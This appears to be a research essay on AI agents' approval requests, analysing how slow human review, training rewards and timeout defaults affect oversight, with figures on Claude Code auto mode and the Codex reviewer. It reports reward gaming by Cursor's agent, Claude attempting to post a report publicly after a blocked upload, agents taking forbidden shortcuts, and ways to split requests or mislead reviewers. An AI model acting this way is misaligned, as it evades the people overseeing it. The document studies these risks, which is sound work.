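*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found clear signs that deadlines changed the timing of FDA decisions. Drugs given priority had a six-month deadline. Among those still under review, the approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. Approvals showed no such peak before the deadlines existed.

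Among 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. These figures are adjusted for the disease treated, the drug's novelty and its maker's experience. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the deadlines cut short the final discussions about labels and managing risks.

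I'm still cautious about how much of this the deadlines caused. Nobody assigned drugs to early or late approval at random, and a drug that raised difficult questions could take longer to review and turn out less safe for the same reason. But the most difficult drugs presumably ran past the deadline, which would put them in the comparison group. The analysis also left out drugs that the FDA rejected, so it can't show whether hurried reviewers wrongly rejected more drugs.

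Deadlines also have benefits. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. For a patient who needs a new drug, getting it 14 months sooner can matter more than a moderate rise in the risk that it later receives a warning.

Reviewers can hurry even when nobody sets them a deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at these times had more adverse effects, including deaths. The pattern is consistent with regulators rushing to meet their own targets. If the engineer likes to clear her queue before going home, she could also rush the last batch of the day and make more mistakes.

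In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or holding some approvals made in busy periods for a second review. The company could similarly hold deletions approved late in the day until someone reviewed them again in the morning. That would add a night to the response delay, so it makes sense only for actions that can wait.

### Agent-written code awaiting review

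Programmers already review large amounts of agents' work in batches, usually through pull requests, which are sets of code changes that someone checks before they are added to the main program. Anthropic describes research agents at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, that work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning. The agents don't have to wait for approvals during the night, but the reviewer has to judge many hours of work at once, and later changes may depend on earlier ones.

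The amount of work to review is probably growing. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted Claude Code's automatic approval mode, those using it produced about 25% more pull requests. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and more productive programmers may be more likely to choose the mode. But if a team received 25% more pull requests and had no more time for review, each would get 20% less time, which is a bigger cut than a single promotion makes to a patent examiner's time per application.

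Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that, besides reviewing a coding agent's work afterwards, they set limits in advance, planned with the agent and watched it work. These habits can reduce what is left to check at the end. However, Mitchell and colleagues describe developers who assume code is correct if it passes its automated tests, and who become "cognitively distant from the code they must review". Neither account measures how many faults reviewers miss as pull requests get larger or more numerous. A team could find out by planting known faults in pull requests of different sizes and counting how many its reviewers catch.

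## How slow approval discourages asking

A reviewer's delays can change how she reads requests and also reduce how many she gets. If she usually takes all night to answer, the agent may conclude that asking her isn't worthwhile, or its developer may train it, deliberately or not, to ask less. The company may also get tired of waiting and switch off the approval gate.

### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model an agent's decision to ask as a game that runs over many steps. At each step the agent has a proposed action. It can play, which means carrying the action out on its own, or ask. At the same moment, the human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it:

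| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The human can replace or stop the action |

The human can't override an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what makes an agent defer voluntarily, so the game fits questions and company rules better than it fits a gate that software enforces.

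In the main version, both players get the same reward, which subtracts a large penalty for an unsafe action and separate penalties whenever the agent asks or the human oversees. The paper treats the penalty for asking as the mental effort of dealing with a query, but it can also include the time spent waiting.

Take the database example again. Deleting the table without a check loses 5 on average, from a 10% chance of losing 50. The gain from safe deletions is the same in every case here, so we can leave it out. Suppose that overseeing takes effort worth 1 and that each hour of waiting loses 1. The shared payoffs are:

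| | 1-hour wait, engineer trusts | 1-hour wait, engineer oversees | 7-hour wait, engineer trusts | 7-hour wait, engineer oversees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −5 | −6 | −5 | −6 |
| Agent asks | −6 | −2 | −12 | −8 |

With a one-hour wait, the best combination is for the agent to ask and the engineer to oversee. With a seven-hour wait, the agent does better to act without asking, whether or not the engineer oversees. The switch comes at four hours, when the combined burden of waiting and overseeing equals the loss they prevent.

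The one-hour case has a second, worse stable outcome, in which the agent always plays and the engineer always trusts. Neither can improve the payoff by changing alone, because it falls from −5 to −6 if the agent asks an engineer who doesn't check, or if the engineer oversees an agent that never asks. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. A period of slow replies could therefore lead the agent to stop asking and the engineer to stop checking, and both habits could persist after her replies became quick again. They would have to change together to get back to −2. This is a prediction from the table that would be worth testing on real teams.

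When each player in a game of this kind learns separately, standard methods lead them to an equilibrium, but not necessarily to the better one. In Overman and Bayati's main experiment, the players reached a good one. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one playing the agent and the other the human, practised on 114 office and household scenarios, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On 30 new scenarios, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. But the model playing the human answered within the same step, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent learns from a person who takes hours.

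### When the agent's interest matches the human's

Overman and Bayati also prove that, under two conditions, an agent that gains by asking less can't harm the human by doing so.

The first condition is that the game has a potential, meaning we can write the agent's value as Φ + U_A and the human's as Φ + U_H. The shared part, Φ, depends on both players' choices, while U_A depends only on the human's choices and U_H only on the agent's. The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that U_H never falls when the agent switches from asking to playing, so the human gets no benefit from being asked beyond what Φ already includes.

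Now suppose the agent switches from asking to playing in one situation, and gains. The human hasn't changed her behaviour, so U_A is the same as before and the whole gain must come from Φ. Her own value changes by

change in Φ + change in U_H,

and neither term is negative, so she can't be worse off.

If the two players have identical rewards, both conditions hold automatically and the result is nearly trivial. Making a real agent's reward match what the human cares about is the hard part. The ask-burden assumption fails if, for instance, the engineer learns from requests what her agents are doing, or is legally required to approve deletions.

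Delay can also make the agent's interests diverge from the company's. Suppose nothing depends on the cleanup until morning, so the company loses nothing by waiting seven hours, but the developer trained the agent with a penalty of 1 for each idle hour. If the engineer is willing to oversee, the agent's payoffs are −6 for playing and −8 for asking, so it plays. The company's payoffs are −6 if the agent plays and −1 if it asks. By playing instead of asking, the agent gains 2 and leaves the company worse off by 5.

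Overman and Bayati give a limit on this kind of damage. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the human's value by no more than 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. When γ is 0.9, the limit is 40κ, so a small mismatch at each step can still allow a large loss.

### An agent that expects a careless yes

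In the original game, neither player has private information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives both players some. Only the human knows how she values the possible outcomes, and the agent knows something about the action that she can't see.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. The action is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot's sensors have detected a failing bracket. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so to her the action is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If the robot asks, and she doesn't treat the request itself as a warning, she will say yes. The robot therefore expects asking to reduce the payoff by 100 and change nothing else, so it doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

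If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the request tells the operator what she needs to know and she stops the action. Asking is then worthwhile when

b > cost of asking/(harm avoided − cost of overseeing),

where b is the chance, in the robot's estimate, that this particular operator would want the action stopped. Some operators might care only about speed. Overseeing is free in the example, so the threshold is 100/840, or about 12%. The robot's estimate is 50%, and it should ask. If a slower reply raised the cost of asking to 500, the threshold would be about 60% and the robot should stay silent.

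An agent may therefore avoid asking because the answer is slow or because it is careless. Tong shows that careless approval can disappear over repeated rounds. The operator may learn from accidents, or the robot may ask even though she will say yes this time, so that she takes its next request seriously. The second method needs a slightly higher b because the benefit arrives a round later.

These results are theorems about players who calculate well, but many of the language models that You and colleagues tested barely responded to a penalty for waiting in the prompt. If a model asks less after months of slow answers, it more likely learned to do so in training than worked it out during deployment.

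### How training could teach an agent not to ask

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes attempts like those with above-average rewards more likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task with a missing detail. It guesses in six, and three of the guesses are right. It asks in the other two. If nobody in the training environment can answer, both of these attempts fail and score below the average reward of 3/8, so the model learns to ask less, although guessing works only half the time. If a person or a simulated user had answered, both would have succeeded and scored above the average of 5/8, and the model would have learned to ask more.

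A reward for speed could have a similar effect even when somebody answers. Suppose success is worth 1, each hour of waiting subtracts 0.05, a guess is right 80% of the time and an answer always leads to success. Asking then beats guessing only if the answer comes within four hours. A model that learned this from slow reviewers might go on guessing for a user who replies in a minute, unless it could distinguish fast responders from slow ones.

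Both effects are hypotheses. The experiments below varied whether rewards encouraged good questions, but none varied how long answers took or measured whether a model trained with nobody to ask becomes less likely to ask.

The nearest evidence for the first effect comes from *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tested whether models decline to answer questions that they can't answer properly. It followed one model based on Llama 3.1 through its stages of training. The model became less likely to abstain after reinforcement learning on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. But for questions with missing information, the sharp drop came earlier, when the model was learning to imitate example answers. *AbstentionBench* suggests that this happened because the training data contained too few such questions. That explanation resembles the hypothesis, since a model can't learn to notice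 missing information from tasks where nothing is missing. However, declining to answer is different from asking somebody and waiting for a reply, so the evidence is indirect.

The way developers measure success may also discourage asking. Trinh and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmarks give full information and score only the result, so an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly gets the same mark as one that asked. A developer who selects models by these scores has no reason to prefer one that asks.

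### Training that made agents ask more

Training can just as easily push in the other direction. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 36-billion-parameter model on vague coding and web-research tasks, with a simulated user to answer its questions. Besides rewarding task success, they added a small bonus when all the questions were easy to answer, and subtracted 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would take real work to answer. They also rewarded the model for following the user's stated preferences.

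Training that rewarded only task success hardly changed the share of sessions that demanded little effort from the user, which went from 43.7% to 42.5% on the coding task and from 37.6% to 39.6% on the research task. Training with all the rewards raised the share to 75.6% on coding and 47.7% on research. The fully trained model asked questions in every coding session with a vague request, up from half before training, and seldom asked when the request was precise.

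Without the rewards and penalties for questions, the model asked more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or could answer only with effort. This is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts for a slow reviewer, probably because the simulated user replied at once, so asking caused no delay. Sun and colleagues also trained versions with nobody to ask, but they reported only how well those versions did the task, not whether they became less willing to ask.

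Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final bonus for the share of gaps it found. The trained model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks. Without the final bonus, asking a question raises the expected reward only if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. Subtracting another 0.1 per question for the wait would raise that threshold to 50%. With this small change, a similar experiment could test the effect of delay directly.

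*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trains its coding agent on real users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits. The agent learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

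An agent may learn to ask too much or too little, depending on what its reward leaves out. Cursor's reward left out the user's time.

Training on live use could also be unintentionally biased against slow answers. According to Jackson and colleagues, the method works best when the data come from the version of the model being trained, and most feedback currently arrives within an hour. If the engineer answers a 2 a.m. question at 9 a.m., the version that asked it may already be out of date. A company that discarded such late data would give the model credit only for questions that people answered quickly. It is unclear whether any company does this. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to return to their users only every few hours in future, and say they are adapting their training to less frequent feedback.

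### Careless approvals as training data

Mitchell and colleagues describe a related danger when developers treat approvals as a sign of success. As reviewers tire or lose track of what their agents are doing, they approve more without checking. If those approvals feed into training, the agent learns to produce whatever gets approved quickly, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the agent's work harder to check, so later approvals are even less reliable.

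This can happen without the developer wanting it, as long as what reviewers approve differs from what is correct. If reviewers caught harmful requests at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would approve about 86 of every 100, and a training system that counted approval as success would reward all 86.

Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential", and their paper makes an argument but has no experiment of its own. Each link has some support, since reviewers do approve dangerous requests and Cursor does train on what users do. But nobody has yet shown the whole loop in a deployed agent. Cursor also tracks whether the agent's code stays in the project, which is less likely to result from a reviewer's carelessness than a click on an approval button is.

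It isn't clear that the loop reduces the number of requests, either. An agent whose requests are approved quickly loses little by making them, so it may keep asking as often but write requests that nobody examines. The number could fall if developers treat a high approval rate as proof that the requests were unnecessary, or if they reward agents for interrupting less. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of how well people review. A developer could get such a measure by planting known errors, then exclude approvals from sessions where the reviewer missed one.

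### Users who switch off the prompts

The evidence that people remove approval gates is much more direct. Anthropic published these figures for Claude Code as of June 2026:

| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Users who have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval | 49.5% |
| Users who allow every shell command | 5% |
| Users who allow any program in a language such as Python | 43% |
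| Users who have ever turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks off | 25% |

The first three rows cover people who use the command-line version. Shell commands are typed instructions that run programs and change files. A rule that allows any Python program is nearly as broad as one that allows everything, because a Python program can delete a database or send files to an outside server. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all users, as they seem to be, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

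These figures show that many people give up most of the gate's protection, but not that they do so because of delay. The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once. Some of the sessions without checks may run in an isolated environment where an agent can't do much damage. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted its automated reviewer because "permission fatigue" was pushing engineers to bypass the checks. Fatigue from many prompts is a different complaint from having to wait, though a user who starts a long job, goes to lunch and returns to find it stopped at the first prompt has both complaints.

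In Claude Code, the person who turns off approvals is usually the one who would have answered the requests. She saves her own time and takes on much of the risk. In a company, the people who wait may not be the ones who would lose a database table, and a manager who sees only the idle agents could remove an approval requirement that was worth keeping. To find out how much delay matters, a company could compare how often users turn off approvals after slow responses and after quick ones, among users who received the same number of prompts.

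### Hard stops and prior authorisation in medicine

Hospitals have removed a safeguard because it delayed treatment. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues reported a randomised trial of an alert that almost completely blocked clinicians from ordering warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a common antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Clinicians who got the alert dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13.5% under normal practice. But four patients had to wait for drugs they needed, and the trial ended early.

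That is a small number of cases, and the hospitals acted because of possible harm to patients rather than impatience. Still, it resembles an approval gate more closely than a bedside alarm does, because the clinician couldn't simply carry on. It also shows why counting blocked actions isn't enough to judge a gate, since some of the orders held up here were right.

Prior authorisation, where an insurer must agree to pay for a treatment before the patient gets it, can lead doctors to choose treatments they don't have to ask for. Tennessee's Medicaid programme, the state's public health insurance for people on low incomes, introduced it for brand-name anti-inflammatory drugs. In 1995, Walter Smalley and colleagues reported that spending on anti-inflammatory drugs as a group had fallen by 53% over two years. Doctors switched many patients to cheaper generic versions, and overall use fell by 19%.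 Spending on other medical care didn't rise, which suggests that most patients were no worse off.

The result was less reassuring in Maine, where Stephen Soumerai and colleagues found in 2008 that patients who started antipsychotic drugs under a similar rule were 29% more likely to interrupt or change their treatment. A generic painkiller contains the same drug as the brand-name version or a close relative, but a patient with schizophrenia may do badly on a substitute.

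Prior authorisation also involves paperwork and the risk of refusal, so neither study isolates the effect of waiting. But the contrast between them is useful for thinking about agents. If slow approval for deletions leads an agent to archive tables instead, the company loses only some storage. Avoiding the request does damage if the agent empties the table instead, or leaves an urgent security fix undone.

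### When fewer questions are better

An agent that asks for approval less often isn't necessarily worse. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, a harmful action takes ten hours to repair, and the reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful requests. Each prompt then saves an average of 0.136 × 0.001 × 600 minutes of repair time, or about five seconds. If the reviewer takes longer than that to read and answer a prompt, the user is right to want it removed. If the agent asked only about kinds of action where one in twenty is harmful, each prompt would save about four minutes at the same catch rate.

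Anthropic has some evidence from real use that fewer human approvals needn't mean more harm. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with its automated reviewer. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, and the two groups may have had different users and tasks. It also concerns replacing the human check with an automated one, so it isn't evidence in favour of the 25% of sessions that started with no check at all.

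Asking more questions may not help an agent, even when it lacks information. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested booking agents by replacing about 40% of the sentences in simulated customers' replies with "[inaudible]". A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agents ask five times as often after a gap. Success rose by 1.9 points for an untrained agent and fell by 1.2 points for a trained one.

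The agents were asking about the wrong things. They marked as missing about half of the details they had already received, and even when told which details were actually missing, they didn't act on that information. When Bao and colleagues went back to 150 points where a gap seemed to have removed something important, one request at the right moment recovered far more than asking after every gap.

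Strictly limiting questions doesn't solve the problem either. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) varied the maximum number of clarifications in airline and retail tasks. Allowing two questions didn't improve on allowing none. Higher limits raised the success rate from about 15% to over 21%, and the benefit continued up to a limit of 16. Beyond that, the agents took more steps without succeeding more often.

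Penalizing each question can lead an agent to drop the poor ones and keep the good ones. In Sun and colleagues' coding experiment, the model trained with all the rewards scored 56.3 on the task, compared with 53.4 for the version with no penalty for bad questions. Tong's robot gives another reason to ask selectively, since a request is a stronger warning when the reviewer rarely gets one.

Delay can filter out less important questions in this way, but only if the agent judges the value of each question well. In the Oversight Game with a seven-hour wait, an agent should still ask about any action with an expected loss above 8, so it drops only the less important questions. An agent that overlooks the quarterly report will mistake the question about the table for one of these and drop it too. When a user allows every Python program, the agent no longer requests approval for any of them, including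 the dangerous ones.

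## What happens when no answer comes

Users who switch off the approval gate have decided in advance that the agent will go ahead without their reply. A company that keeps the gate has to choose what the agent does by default when a request times out.

Take the cleanup with the 6 a.m. deadline again, and the engineer who has a 39% chance of answering in time. With the same values as before (a 90% chance that nobody uses the table, a gain of 10 or a loss of 50), refusing on silence is worth 3.5 on average and deleting on silence 6.0. The company has some other options:

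- After two hours, the software could pass the request to a colleague who takes an hour on average to reply, but who knows the database less well and catches only half of the harmful deletions.
- At 6 a.m. the agent could rename the table, so that anything still using it fails visibly and someone can change the name back. This frees no storage, and suppose the disruption loses 2 if the table is in use.
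- At 6 a.m. the agent could copy the table to cheap storage and delete the original. Suppose this gains 8 instead of 10, and that having to restore the table loses 5.

| If nobody answers | Average payoff | Chance of destroying a table in use |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 3.5 | 0% |
| Delete | 6.0 | 6% |
| Pass to the colleague, then refuse | 6.4 | 3% |
| Rename | 3.4 | 0% |
| Archive | 7.6 | 0%, if the copy works |

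The agent could also leave the request open and do other work. In this table, that counts as refusing until she replies, but the company also gets the other work done.

The numbers are invented, and different ones would change the order. But archiving has an advantage over deletion that doesn't depend much on them, which is that an overconfident agent does much less damage. Archiving beats leaving the table alone whenever the chance that nobody uses the table is above 38%, while for deletion that chance must be above 83%.

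### Refusing when time runs out

Most published designs that set a time limit for approval block the action when it expires. Sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* waits five minutes for approval and skips the action if none comes. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a safe fallback when nobody responds, "typically blocking the operation". It lists approval systems with no time limit as a common mistake because the agent can stall indefinitely.

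At 2 a.m. the engineer has about a 1% chance of answering within five minutes, so the request is nearly pointless. Five minutes may be too short even when she is at her desk. With ten agents sharing her, the average delay was six minutes, and in the same queueing model, 43% of requests took more than five. A company that copied the sample code would drop a large share of its requests while she was working steadily through them.

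Refusing a deletion when no answer comes protects the table, but it also blocks some deletions that would have been safe. It usefully encourages the agent to ask early, but leaves it with no permitted way to proceed after the deadline. In the experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, agents took a forbidden shortcut much more often when the official route was blocked.

The wording of a refusal may affect what the agent does next. An agent that receives only "denied" can't tell whether the engineer objected or was asleep. It should drop the idea if she objected, but ask again in the morning if she was asleep. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends that every refusal name its source, such as a person, a rule or the absence of anyone to respond, and state that the action did not happen. It warns that a bare refusal can lead to retries and workarounds, but leaves open whether better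 wording prevents them.

The same paper has a stricter rule for scheduled runs with nobody there, where the agent immediately refuses anything that would need a person's answer. For a cleanup that starts overnight, this gives up the 39% chance of a reply but saves a blocked agent four hours of waiting. It also means someone has to redesign the job so it can finish without asking.

### Treating silence as consent

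Letting the agent delete when no one replies gives it a bad incentive if it can choose when to ask. A request at 2 a.m. has a 39% chance of being reviewed before the deadline, compared with 2% for one at 5.50 a.m. An agent that gained from every completed deletion would do best to ask at the last minute, and its log would still show that it had asked.

None of the systems in this section approves an action because nobody replied. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes its author's own software, which never answers an approval request automatically while running. Going ahead without an answer can still be reasonable when doing nothing also causes harm. A robotaxi that waits at a dark intersection blocks the road, and Waymo responded to its backlog by having its cars request confirmation less often.

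### Passing the request to somebody else

In AWS's workflow service, a request that times out can go to a second reviewer or to management before the software resorts to blocking it. This protects the company when a reviewer is absent, but it takes up someone else's time.

Passing an unanswered request to a second person works only if that person reviews it. In the example, passing it on beats deleting when no one answers only if the colleague catches at least 38% of harmful deletions. A colleague who approves everything would bring the average down to 4.7 and sign off on a deletion that nobody had checked. If the agent could choose whom to ask, it might come to favour whoever approves most readily, so the software should probably ask people in a fixed order.

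A second reviewer starts with less context than the first. AWS recommends saving the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences before the software sends the alert, so whoever opens the request can read them.

Agents can also pass problems to other agents. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a team of agents in which a request that times out goes to a supervising agent, while work that doesn't depend on the request continues. The supervisor can clarify the request, find a replacement for the missing piece or end that branch as a failure. But it can't supply information that only the finance department has, such as whether finance still needs a table.

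### Taking a step that someone can undo

Renaming the table frees no storage, so it is useful mainly as a test. If something breaks, somebody still needs the table. But the quarterly report reads its table only about every 90 days, so a one-week test has roughly an 8% chance of including a reading. The company would have to wait a whole quarter before treating silence as evidence that nobody uses the table. An archived copy would have to be kept that long too. If the software deletes it after 30 days, the data could be gone before the report next needs it.

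Some approval systems already favour reversible steps. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes business software that adjusts each action's risk level before deciding whether it needs approval. An action that nobody can undo goes up one level, so renaming a table scores lower than deleting it and may not need approval.

Under their rules, an action goes up one level if it affects more than ten things, goes up another if it is a batch of more than five, and goes down one if it affects exactly one. Deleting twenty tables together therefore scores three levels higher than deleting one. An agent could exploit such a system by making twenty separate requests, which might avoid review altogether unless the software also counted the agent's recent actions.

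*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes software that lets a coding agent's command run, records its effects and only then has a model decide whether to keep the result. This helps when a command's text reveals little about what it does. The model also has to account for later effects, such as a script that will run the next time someone installs the program.

### Carrying on, and acting on a late answer

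An agent that does other work while waiting for an answer needs a way to return to its request. *SemaClaw* saves the agent's reason for the request along with the call, so the session can resume after any delay. But the database may have changed by the time a late approval arrives, so the approved call may no longer be appropriate.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate that ties each permission to the exact action, the version of the company's rules and a snapshot of the system's state. In the paper's example, the gate refuses a pending request if the state has changed. If the snapshot recorded when anyone last read the table, and someone read it at 4 a.m., the agent could not use an approval based on the state at 2 a.m. A snapshot of the whole database would be too broad, because the database changes all night and every late approval would be useless.

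Fatmi tested the gate on a single computer. It refused or postponed the action in all 200 trials of timeouts and emergency stops, and it rejected all 50,000 attempts to act under outdated rules. The tests didn't measure whether the resulting decisions were good.

The agent also has to carry out what the person approved. In one set of tests, *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents completed 293 of 300 approved actions and none of the 300 that were refused. In a larger set of tests, agents left 68 of 3,300 approved actions unfinished. GPT-6.1-Sol accounted for 44 of these, Claude Haiku 5.5 for 18 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for six.

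In most of the seven unfinished cases in the first set, the agent asked another question. One agent cancelled an order but asked again about a second cancellation that the user had already approved. Another mentioned a price difference and asked for confirmation, which may have been right. A 2% rate is low, but if the engineer approves a deletion and then goes to a meeting, an unnecessary second question starts the wait again.

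### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

Model developers also publish guidance on when an agent should stop. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires an agent and its user to agree on a scope of autonomy. The scope covers the goals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user accepts and the points where the agent must pause for approval. It must also include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope.

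In the database example, a timer set for 6 a.m. would end the cleanup with the table still in place. The agent couldn't justify deleting it by calculating that deletion was better on average, because OpenAI never allows actions outside the scope, even when they seem to be in the user's interest. If the user had put such deletions within the scope, OpenAI would let the agent make reasonable assumptions when uncertainty remained, as long as it avoided significant risks that nobody had approved.

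The document recommends making a backup and doing a trial run before any irreversible step. In one example, which resembles the database cleanup, a user asks for old promotional emails to be deleted. The recommended response proposes archiving them instead and showing the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. OpenAI also warns against a scope so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions and start approving them automatically. It acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the document.

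Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* says people should keep control over how an agent pursues their goals, "particularly before high-stakes decisions are made". In its example, an agent finds that a company is overspending on software subscriptions, and the company would probably want to approve any cancellations.

A few lines of instructions from a developer could also influence whether an agent with an unanswered question carries on or holds back. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, for example, offers two sample prompts for unclear requests. One has Claude infer the most useful action and proceed, using its tools to look up missing details. The other has it do research and make recommendations until the user explicitly asks for changes.

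### How auto mode decides

An automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks actions in place of a person, removes most of the wait. Anthropic made one the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an earlier version worked:

1. File reads and searches go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder, which programmers can check and undo later.
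2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If it answers that the action should not run, the same model looks at the case again, this time reasoning through it before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the output of tools, which might contain an attacker's instructions. The software also suspends very broad user rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let commands run without review.

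The classifier mainly decides whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up old branches" of a project, for example, doesn't authorise a mass deletion. By that standard, an instruction to tidy a database probably doesn't authorise deleting a particular table, so auto mode might well block the deletion at 2 a.m. even if nobody used the table.

### What the agent does after a block

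When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue the task without working around the decision. In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval, so an agent that keeps proposing blocked actions can again be left waiting overnight. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the run instead.

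False alarms could also trigger the limit. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so an agent that took only harmless actions would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 actions on average. With only the quick yes-or-no check, which wrongly blocked 8.5%, it would reach twenty after about 235. The second check makes long unattended runs practical, but it also lets more dangerous actions through.

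Codex has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent needs no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 actions a night would stop for a person about once every three nights, compared with 72 times a night under manual approval.

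### How well automated reviewers work

The published tests of auto mode cover different things, and Anthropic ran or paid for most of them:

| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from staff use | Anthropic | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Anthropic | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Anthropic | Missed 5.7% |
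| Attacks inserted into coding sessions | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | Missed 12%, then 7% after changes |
| 720 attempts to hijack the agent through web pages and tool results | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | None succeeded |

The 17% is probably the most relevant figure for the database example, because it comes from mistakes Claude actually made. But it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It also describes the earlier version, before the changes that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, helped test.

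Apollo kept some of its attacks secret from Anthropic and used them to test the improved version of auto mode. The improved version caught about half of the secret attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version had missed 12% of them, the improved version would miss about 8%. The published 7% miss rate includes attacks that Anthropic had already seen, so it may be slightly too low.

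The hijacking test is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works. Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing left to catch. The comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.8% of the time with its automated reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

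In OpenAI's own tests, the Codex reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they advise against treating it as a guarantee of security.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Among flagged sessions, 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval contained serious unrequested harm. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. A model graded the sessions, which came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

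The gap could come from the way the systems flag sessions. If 24 sessions in each mode contained serious harm, but the systems flagged 1,000 auto-mode sessions and only 381 manual ones, the rates would be 2.4% and 6.3%. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if a dangerous command that it blocked was enough to get a session flagged. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, or how many sessions there were in total, so the comparison can't show which mode is safer overall.

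### Mistakes that the agent and the reviewer share

A second check helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. If an agent is wrong about 10% of the deletions it proposes and a reviewer independently misses 17% of those errors, 1.7% of the proposed deletions are harmful and still go through. If the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the agent and misses half of the errors, the figure is 5%.

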